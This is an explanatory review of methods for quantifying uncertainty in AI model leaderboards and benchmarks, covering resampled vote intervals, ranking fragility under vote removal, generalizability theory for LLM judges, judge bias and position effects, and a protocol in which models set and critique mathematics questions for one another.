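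Two models' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. In an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu rate agent A at 1140 (interval 1073 to 1206) and agent B at 1050 (interval 988 to 1111). They simulate 2,000 leaderboards by drawing each rating from a bell curve, which avoids resampling the votes. A comes first in 97.3% of them. B could overtake A only if A's rating were much too high, B's much too low, or both, and errors that large are rare.

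A bootstrap interval covers only chance variation in the votes people cast, because all 1,000 refits use votes from the same voters, with the same mix of prompts and opponents.

### Votes that belong together

Resampling single votes treats each vote as independent evidence. Suppose 100 people each cast ten votes on the same two models, and some of them always prefer the shorter answer. A resample of single votes includes a few from nearly everyone, so the influence of that preference hardly changes between resamples. But a new group of 100 people could include many more or many fewer who always prefer the shorter answer. Resampling whole voters, with all ten of a person's votes included or left out together, reproduces this variation and gives a wider interval.

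If each voter casts m votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the interval becomes wider by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the interval is 38% wider, and the 1,000 votes give only as much information as about 526 independent ones.

The same applies to answers that share a prompt. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals by four language models, using 200 sets of background literature. Each model writes one proposal per set, so each set gives six pairs to judge. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11–27%, but the order of the models was the same in all 10,000 refits.

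The wider intervals sometimes change the conclusions. In *StudentBench* (2026), 51 experts wrote 2,028 reviews of AI tutors. After the researchers allowed for repeated reviews by the same expert, Claude Opus 5 was no longer significantly different from Opus 4.8 in planning lessons, or from GPT-5.5 in designing practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro test by their 14 subjects, which made it harder to separate neighbouring models, mainly those between fourth and seventh place.

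Grouping votes by prompt makes no difference if each prompt appears only once. Lee (2026) grouped Arena votes this way in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, and the typical standard error stayed the same to three decimal places because Arena's users rarely submit the same prompt. Votes by the same person could still be correlated, so Kovuru and Jannu group votes by voter and publish an interval only if there are more voters than models.

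### New questions, new wordings or new subjects

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the choice of group can matter. It uses 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Each model answered every question under 100 wordings of the prompt, giving 570,000 answers per model.

Their method tests every pair of models for a significant difference, with a correction for the number of tests. If two of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, the method places that model between third and sixth.

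When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as separate evidence, each model had a single possible rank. Treating each wording as one unit gave almost the same result. But when they treated each subject as one unit, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The models' average scores were identical in all three analyses. Only the estimated noise changed, because the gaps between models varied much more from subject to subject than from wording to wording.

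The single ranks are right for someone interested only in those questions, but anyone who wants to know how the models would rank on new subjects needs the wider ranges. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) similarly uses one kind of interval for a model's rank on a particular task and another for predicting its rank on future tasks.

### Removing the most influential votes

The bootstrap changes the votes at random. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, instead looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. They could not try every set, because 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs, even before counting larger sets.

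Their test fits Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes and picks two models with similar ratings. For each vote, it estimates how much the gap between the two would change if that vote were removed. It bases this estimate on how quickly the fitted ratings change with the vote's weight, so it doesn't need to refit the ratings for each vote. The test then removes the votes that do most to keep the higher-rated model ahead, refits the ratings to the remaining votes and checks whether the order has changed. Refitting confirms any change the test reports, but the test can still miss some changes because votes that matter little individually may matter a lot together.

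On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved the second-placed model into first place. The top two models were both previews of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the second-placed model had lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for programming projects to put on a CV. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 both pairs of answers, it preferred the GPT-4 model's answer each time.

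They ran the same test on other platforms and on two sports.

| Data | Judge | Votes or matches | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
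| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was the most robust of the AI platforms because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also has only six models, so close contests for first place are less likely. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on LLM verdicts.

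### Why two votes were enough

A vote has the most influence when its result is unexpected. Suppose a model has been in 1,000 battles, typically with a 75% chance of winning, and one of them was a loss that had only a 5% chance under the rating formula. If the other ratings stay fixed, removing that loss raises the model's rating by about 0.9 Elo points. Removing two such losses can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are less than two points apart. Closing a gap of 100 points would require removing more than 100 such losses, and a model rarely loses that often to opponents it should beat 95% of the time.

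A further experiment confirms that the two GPT-4 models were almost tied. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 of the trials. On every other platform, the leader stayed first in every trial. Removing 1% of the votes adds very little noise, so a lead that disappears in 23% of trials must be tiny, roughly 7% of its standard error. An ordinary bootstrap would have put the leader ahead of its rival in about 53% of refits.

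The leader was harder to overtake when its closest rivals were gone. After the researchers deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader. After they deleted all battles involving the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. That is only about 0.1% of the votes, but they had to be the 63 whose removal hurt the leader most.

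The results were also fragile when the test used the ranks that Arena published at the time, which took confidence intervals into account. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. This is a weaker result than a new outright leader, because any model joining or leaving the group in first place counted as a change.

If Arena collected ten times as many votes in the same proportions, its confidence intervals would shrink by about two-thirds, but the removal test would still have to remove about the same share of votes to change the ranking. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a lead depends on a few odd results. It doesn't estimate the probability that a new set of votes would reverse the order, and a swap between models with nearly equal ratings isn't evidence that models far apart could swap places.

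### Careless votes

Some voters may click without reading the answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated this by giving random labels to part of an Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes, and followed three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
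| Llama 2 13B Chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, one of three models rose five places, another fell five and the third didn't move. Random votes pull all ratings closer together. A win rate of 64% becomes about 62.6%, which shrinks a lead of 100 Elo points to about 90. That effect shouldn't favour any model, so the moves in opposite directions look like noise among closely rated models. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, which made their ranks easier to disturb.

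Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real voters are careless. Filtering them out is also hard, because careful people disagree too. Four computer science students were given clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and their agreement was often close to chance. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate the rankings on voting sites.

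### How many models share first place?

On a scored test, different tasks could change the ranking just as different votes could on Arena. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the tasks of 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again each time. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first with a score of 79.2%. These two came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%.

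The ordinary bootstrap overstates certainty about which of two nearly tied models is better. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A scores one standard error higher by luck. Full-size resamples centre on this lucky gap, so A comes first in 84% of them, although it would come first in only half of all new tests. Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks per resample instead of 500, which adds noise and lowers A's share to 77%. That is closer to half but still too high, and the smaller resamples also make small genuine leads look less certain than they are.

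They then grouped the models into tiers. Starting from the top, a model joins the current tier if its range and the ranges of all the models already in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the ranges of 13 models all include sixth place, so these models form the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The size of a tier depends on how wide the ranges are. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models with 80% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges.

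Xu and colleagues use the same resamples to estimate how much luck inflates a winning score. For the SWE-bench leaders, the estimate is 0.9 percentage points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than this. To test a correction for this inflation, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

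### Reporting near-ties

Telling two models apart takes far more votes when they are close. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a difference takes about 2.63/δ² votes in battles between the two models, excluding ties, where δ is the win rate minus 0.5. A lead of 100 Elo points needs about 130 votes, a lead of 30 points about 1,400, and the seven points between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon about 26,000. Battles against shared opponents add evidence, but a leaderboard often still can't separate its top models. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result doesn't show that two models are equal, because there may only have been too few votes.

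With enough votes, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. A lead of three Elo points means a 50.4% chance of winning, which would hardly matter to a user. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing in advance the smallest difference that matters, then testing whether the gap between two models exceeds it. When they ignored differences of less than two percentage points on MMLU, the models' rank ranges overlapped even in the analysis that had given each model a single rank.

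A leaderboard should therefore show a range of ranks beside each rank, as Arena does with its rank spread, and state how often each leading model comes first when the votes are resampled. Arena's spread is cautious because it combines the best case for one model with the worst case for all its rivals. For two neighbouring models, the gap between their scores, with an interval for that gap, is more informative than a separate interval for each score.

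For example, the Google model has 1487 ± 3 points and the Moonshot model has 1485 ± 10. If the errors are independent, the gap is 2 ± 10 points, and the Google model would finish ahead in about 65% of refits. The leaderboard should also show whether those refits resampled individual votes or all of each voter's votes together.

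## How can the effects of judge, prompts and model be separated?

Separating the effects of judges, prompts and models requires a crossed design, in which every model answers every prompt and every judge scores every answer. If one language model judged every answer, a bootstrap cannot show how a different judge would have scored them.

The method for analysing such data is generalizability theory. It comes from educational testing, where examiners similarly needed to separate the effects of pupils, questions and markers. Most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, who had done most of the research in the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*).

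### Three sources of variation

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then score all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores, with the judges in the columns.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
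| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| All models | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Ratings vary partly because the models differ, with averages from 7.13 to 8.75, and partly because some judges are stricter than others. Gemini's marks average 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but this doesn't affect the ranking as long as the same judges rate every model.

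The rest is the system-by-judge interaction, which arises because particular judges favour particular models. GPT-5.2 is a strict judge, with marks 0.66 points below the overall average. Its own answers average 8.72 across all judges, so without an interaction it would have given them about 8.06, but it gave them 8.67. The interaction can change the ranking. Each of the top two models ranks itself first, GPT-5.2 by 0.47 points over Gemini and Gemini by 0.17 points over GPT-5.2.

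Self-preference is only one possible cause, because judges also differ in how widely they spread their marks. Qwen gave all five models marks between 7.87 and 8.02, which helped the weakest model (Qwen itself) and hurt the strongest.

Generalizability theory measures each source of variation by its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. For these 25 averages, a standard analysis of variance gives about 0.44 for the models, 0.34 for the judges' strictness and 0.33 for the interaction between model and judge. Estimates from five models and five judges are very rough, but they suggest that the interaction was not much smaller than the real differences between the models.

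### The error formula

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to benchmarks that use LLM judges. The thing being measured is a "system", meaning a model in a particular configuration. When all systems share the same prompts and judges, the error variance of a system's average score is:

σ²_δ = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i × n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i × n_j × n_r)

The terms are:

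- n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of prompts (or "items"), of judges, and of times each judge scores each answer.
- σ²_si is the system-by-prompt interaction. It is large if one system is better at code and another at poetry.
- σ²_sj is the system-by-judge interaction.
- σ²_sij is the part that arises because a judge favours a system only on certain prompts.
- σ²_e is the random variation when a judge scores the same answer again.

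The formula leaves out prompt difficulty and judge strictness because they raise or lower every system's score equally. They would matter if a score were compared with a fixed pass mark.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in the average scores that reflects real differences between systems:

coefficient = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

Here σ²_s is the variance of those real differences. A coefficient of 1 means that other prompts and judges of the same kind would give the same results. Researchers often aim for at least 0.8.

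### The limit with a single judge

Suppose an evaluator uses one judge and keeps adding prompts. Three of the four error terms have the number of prompts in the denominator, so they shrink towards zero. The system-by-judge term does not, because a judge that favours one system keeps favouring it on new prompts. With one judge, the coefficient therefore cannot exceed:

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

If σ²_s is 0.10 and σ²_sj is 0.05, the limit with one judge is 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, however many prompts are used. Averaging over judges divides the interaction variance by the number of judges, which raises the limit to 0.80 with two judges and 0.86 with three. The rough variances from the table of five models and five judges give a single-judge limit of 0.57.

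An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reflect this limit, because it keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on 4,676 Arena battles, which three judges scored under five wordings of their instruction. Messing built 95% intervals from a single judge and wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all judges and wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 battles but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the extra battles narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

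### How high is the limit in practice?

Anand measured the variances from about 350,000 judgements. The study mainly used 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), and nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and one of the six accessed through a different provider. The prompts came from three public benchmarks and a set of prompts that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them.

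| Prompts | Single-judge limit, all nine judges | Single-judge limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges needed assume 30 prompts. With only current judges, three of the four limits are above 0.8, so a single good judge can be enough. Anand concludes that one current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. But the 95% interval for that limit runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the limit could be above or below 0.8.

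The judging instruction also affects the limit. The figures in the table come from one general instruction for all the prompts. Anand then gave eight judges MT-Bench's instruction, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems and questions, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. All three changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

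The limit also applies to human judges, and may be lower for them. On an older test of summaries, Anand found the interaction was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. These ratios imply single-judge limits of about 0.88 to 0.93 for an LLM judge, 0.75 for an expert and 0.60 for a crowd worker. The comparison covers one aspect of one summarisation task, and Anand thinks it probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are.

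### The minimum detectable difference

The same error variance shows how far apart two systems must score before an evaluator can distinguish them at the usual 95% level:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²_δ)

The factor of 2 is there because both systems' scores contain error. If σ²_sj is 0.05 and the number of prompts is unlimited, the minimum is 0.62 points with one judge and 0.36 with three.

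Anand's single-judge minimum ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for the four sets of prompts at the sizes evaluators normally use. But the median improvement in 60 comparisons from published papers was only 0.28 points after conversion to that scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark's minimum of 0.54.

Those improvements may still be real. The minimums come from the nine-judge panel and the general instruction, both of which raise them. Most of the 60 comparisons also used benchmarks that Anand did not measure. The formula uses an average interaction across very different systems. A judge may react similarly to two versions of the same model, which would make smaller differences detectable. However, a study would detect a true difference equal to the minimum only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must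 be about 1.4 times the minimum.

The minimum detectable difference has an advantage over the coefficient because it doesn't depend on how much the systems differ. If σ²_s fell from 0.10 to 0.02 because an evaluator compared only leading models, the coefficient's single-judge limit would fall from 0.67 to 0.29, even though the judges were no less consistent. Anand found a similar drop on MT-Bench, where differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variation in scores for the full set and 2.8% for ten leading models. On Arena-Hard the share stayed fairly high, at 15.7%.

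### Which answer is better?

The single-judge limit was much higher when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Four judges decided every comparison twice in each order. The variance in win rates was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 for the system-by-judge interaction, which gives a limit of 0.986. One likely reason is that judges choosing between answers don't have to agree on what a score of 3 or 4 means.

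The experiment was small, with 11 systems and 19 prompts left after Anand removed incomplete data. The 95% interval for the limit runs from 0.934 to 1. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 to much newer models. Without the 2023 models, the limit was 0.954 to 0.974, and an interval for this narrower group starts at 0.824. Current judges scoring answers one at a time reached similar limits on three of the four prompt sets, so the advantage of pairwise judging is less certain when the judges are good.

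A single judge may also be unable to detect small differences, even when the limit is high. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and almost any judge can rank systems that far apart. With one judge and 500 prompts, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points. Anand recovered 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points, and 37 of them were below that 10.1-point minimum.

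The study's variances suggest that this comes from the judge rather than from the small number of prompts, which is Anand's explanation. With an interaction of 0.0011, the minimum would still be 9.2 points even with unlimited prompts. With 500 prompts, adding a second judge would lower the minimum from 10.1 to 7.5 points. These figures are uncertain because the interaction was estimated from only four judges.

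Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Always putting the evaluated system's answer first can therefore distort the ranking, whereas an equal advantage would raise all win rates by the same amount. For example, if two equally good systems have advantages of 2 and 16 points and always come first, their win rates are 1 and 8 points too high, so the second seems 7 points better. Judging both orders and averaging the results removes this error. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order.

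### Which judges and prompts are acceptable?

A coefficient describes how well results would carry over to other acceptable conditions, and the evaluator has to decide which conditions are acceptable. The MT-Bench limit was 0.600 with all nine judges, 0.691 without the weak judge and 0.798 with only the six current judges. The right figure depends on its use. Someone choosing among current judges needs 0.798, while someone reading older papers may need a figure from a panel that includes older judges.

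The same is true of the systems. If the aim is to rank models regardless of their configuration, differences between configurations count as error, which lowers the nine-judge limit for MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.404.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial on using language models to mark language learners' writing, calls the definition of an acceptable prompt "a substantive decision, not a technical one". The prompts here are instructions to the judge. Putting the same criteria in a different order produces another version of the same test, but adding a criterion changes what is measured, so its effect on the scores shouldn't count as random error. Using near-identical wordings makes the scores look more stable than they are.

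In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the measured effect of the prompt depended heavily on which wordings were included. Four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers and many were cut off. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

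Evaluators must also decide whether the judges are a sample or the whole group of interest. In Kishore's simulated example, with four wordings and three judges, the coefficient is 0.93 if the judges represent all capable language models and 0.98 if the results need to hold only for these three. It is higher in the second case because the judges' particular preferences are then part of what the test measures. A company that will always use the same judge can make this narrower claim, but people running a public leaderboard usually can't.

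*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) warns against measuring a judge's reliability without varying the judge or its instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed science answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu calculated KR-20, a traditional measure of how consistently the parts of a test rank test takers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of the points, so the value provided almost no information about the judge.

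In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The generalizability coefficient similarly depends on how much the systems differ, so a published coefficient should come with the variance between systems. To find out how often a judge is right, an evaluator needs to compare its verdicts with ones known to be correct.

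In Kishore's simulation, adding judges and wordings improved reliability more than repeating the same instruction did. Repeated runs of one judge with one wording had a reliability of about 0.93, but this fell to 0.74 when differences between judges and wordings were included. Running the same judge and wording five times raised the 0.74 to 0.78, while one run each from two judges with two wordings raised it to 0.88.

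### Planning a crossed study

The variances differ between tasks, so Messing recommends a small crossed pilot before the main evaluation. On a safety benchmark with three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and the wording of the instruction accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions. The results above suggest the following pilot for a ranking based on LLM judges.

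| Factor | Levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All those in the ranking | The coefficient depends on how much they differ |
| Prompts | At least 30, from every kind of task | Models have different strengths |
| Judges | At least four, from several developers | One judge can't reveal the interaction |
| Wordings of the judge's instruction | Six to ten, with the same criteria | Three or four give very imprecise estimates |
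| Order of the answers, if pairwise | Both | The advantage of coming first varies between models |
| Repeated verdicts | Two or three, on part of the data | They separate random variation from real disagreement |

A single run that compares each of ten models with one anchor model, using six wordings and four judges, takes 14,400 verdicts. That would cost under four dollars with the cheapest judges, but far more with leading models as judges. Evaluators can save money by testing the extra wordings on only some of the prompts.

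Using judges from different developers is worthwhile. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after adjusting for how the judges used the scale. Running the same judge through another provider added almost no disagreement. Evaluators should also check that their software isn't returning stored answers. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated verdicts were copies of earlier ones, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

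The next step is to put the estimated variances into the error formula and compare designs for the main study. For MT-Bench, Anand's best design was 30 questions and four judges for 120 verdicts per system, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080 verdicts. A second run was never worthwhile.

In the main study, judges can take turns instead of all scoring every answer. With five judges and five answers to each question, the CyclicJudge method has each judge score one answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench by drawing 5,000 samples with five verdicts per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of samples when one judge did all the scoring, 27% when all five judges scored a single answer per question, and 20% when they took turns. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart, so many of these differences were probably swaps between nearly equal models.

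When marks are right-or-wrong or data are incomplete, evaluators can use more flexible statistical models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses one to split the variance and estimate the difficulty of each question. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed a Bayesian version that assesses AI models and their automatic graders together.

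The published results should include:

- the exact version of each judge and every wording of its instruction;
- all the variances, with confidence intervals;
- the coefficient and the minimum detectable difference for the design actually used;
- whether the results are meant to hold for other judges;
- the size of the position effect, if the judging was pairwise.

The confidence intervals matter because a small study can't estimate some of these variances well. In Kishore's simulation with three judges, the estimated variance in strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Zhu simulated 200 studies with three wordings each, and the estimated effect of wording averaged 0.177 across the studies, with a standard deviation of 0.183. Adding prompts would not help in either case, because the studies have too few judges or wordings. A study with only one run can't separate σ²_sij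 from σ²_e at all.

An error that all the judges share looks like a real difference between models, so even a large crossed study can't detect it. On the summarisation test, Anand raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959 by using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and ten articles. Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) found that 16 language models made shared errors when rating primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. When the researchers compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned, the choice of model and prompting method reliably explained only 15% of the error. Measuring this required data on the pupils' progress as well as the judges' ratings.

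## Can a rating be read as capability outside its protocol?

Like Hardy and Kim with their data on pupils' progress, anyone who reads a model's rating as a capability needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as results on different tests, on harder problems or in actual work. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind is enough to support the more modest claim that it would do about as well under a similar protocol.

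### A contest without an answer key

As models improve, people find it harder to write mathematics questions that the best models can't answer, and harder to check the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a protocol in which the models set questions for one another and nobody needs an answer key.

One model, the setter, writes a question and answers it. Every other model may then challenge the question as ill-posed, or the answer as wrong or too obscure to check. A single successful challenge removes the question. This rule stops a model from setting questions that nobody, including itself, can answer.

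The other models then attempt each remaining question. If a model gives up, the setter wins. If it answers, the setter can accept the answer, in which case the answering model wins, or point to a specific error. The two models may argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each, and the models not involved then vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide.

Suppose a model has to count the arrangements that satisfy some condition, and it answers 15 after two pages of working. The setter objects that step four counts one case twice. The adjudicators only have to check step four, which is much easier than checking the whole solution. If they uphold the objection, the setter wins.

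An answer therefore counts as correct unless someone shows that it is wrong, and an error the setter misses counts as a win for the answering model. To look for missed errors, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare unrefuted answers to the same question. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This check misses errors that both models make, because their answers don't contradict each other.

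The protocol gives each model two ratings, one for answering questions and one for setting them. They enter a version of the Rasch formula:

P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the answering rating of the model attempting the question, α is the setter's question-setting rating, and δ is how much harder this question is than the setter's average one. On the Elo scale, if the setter is rated 1500 and the question is 50 points harder than its average, a model with an answering rating of 1650 has a 64% chance of success.

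### How stable are the two ratings?

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the other seven attempted it, for a total of 352 questions and up to 2,464 answers. Adjudicators with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputed claims.

The researchers fitted the ratings to four-fifths of the questions and correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 65% of the time. Arena's ratings of text models predicted only about 61% of votes, but many models on Arena are nearly equal, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 are very far apart.

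The ranking for answering also changed little when the researchers used three different designs for the protocol's prompts. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.952. The average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.929. Two rankings of eight models would have that correlation if three separate pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn. The resulting rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 1, so at most one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, even when GPT-3.5 adjudicated. Some of this stability follows from the rules, because no adjudicator is involved when a model gives up or the setter accepts its answer. But the finding also supports the idea behind the protocol, that a weak judge can check a specific claim about a solution it could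 not have produced. Measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts, the models' critiques were right 88–96% of the time, while their answers were right 16–99% of the time.

These results support the modest claim that the answering ratings would probably be much the same with new questions, differently worded prompts or other adjudicators, at least for these eight models and this kind of mathematics.

### What agreement with mathematics contests shows

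For evidence from outside the protocol, the researchers compared the answering ratings with the models' scores in three mathematics contests written by people.

| Contest | Rank correlation with the answering rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.93 |

These correlations are high, but the choice of models makes high correlations easy to achieve. The models fall into three groups by answering rating. The top group contains four leading models of late 2025 (DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), the middle group contains Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 is last.

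If a rating put every model in the right group but ordered the models within each group at random, and the contests separated the same three groups, its average correlation with the contest results would be 0.83. Marro and colleagues found almost exactly that. The contests therefore confirm that the rating can distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4o and GPT-4o from GPT-5.2, but they provide little evidence that it orders the four leading models correctly, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know.

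Sorting the eight models by release date would produce the same three groups, so any measure on which newer models do better, even one unrelated to mathematics, would correlate similarly with the contests. A more demanding test would use a dozen models released within a few months of one another and compare their ratings with their results on longer problems or in other technical fields.

### Why only one of the ratings is read as capability

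Marro and colleagues interpret the answering rating as a capability because, other things equal, a model that answers difficult questions well is more capable. They warn against reading the question-setting rating this way, since a model that writes harder questions "is not necessarily a better model in any general sense".

One reason is that the question-setting rating combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in the answers. When an answer stands, the question may have been easy or the setter may have missed a mistake, and the result is the same either way. The researchers considered a separate rating for finding errors but abandoned it because they could not distinguish these explanations using the data.

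The rating also depends on the other models in the contest. A setter gains most from questions that it can answer and its rivals can't, so a model with one unusual specialism could rate highly by setting every question as close to it as the assigned field allows. With stronger rivals, the same questions would earn it a lower rating. The answering rating depends on the other models too, but the contests provide an outside check on it. Marro and colleagues report no such check for question-setting. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.69, so how well a model answers questions is only a rough guide to how well it sets them.

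### From easy questions to harder ones

Once models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer distinguish them, but their solutions may still differ. For instance, two agents might fix the same software bug, one with three well-chosen commands and the other after thirty failed attempts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether such differences on easy questions predict how models do on hard ones.

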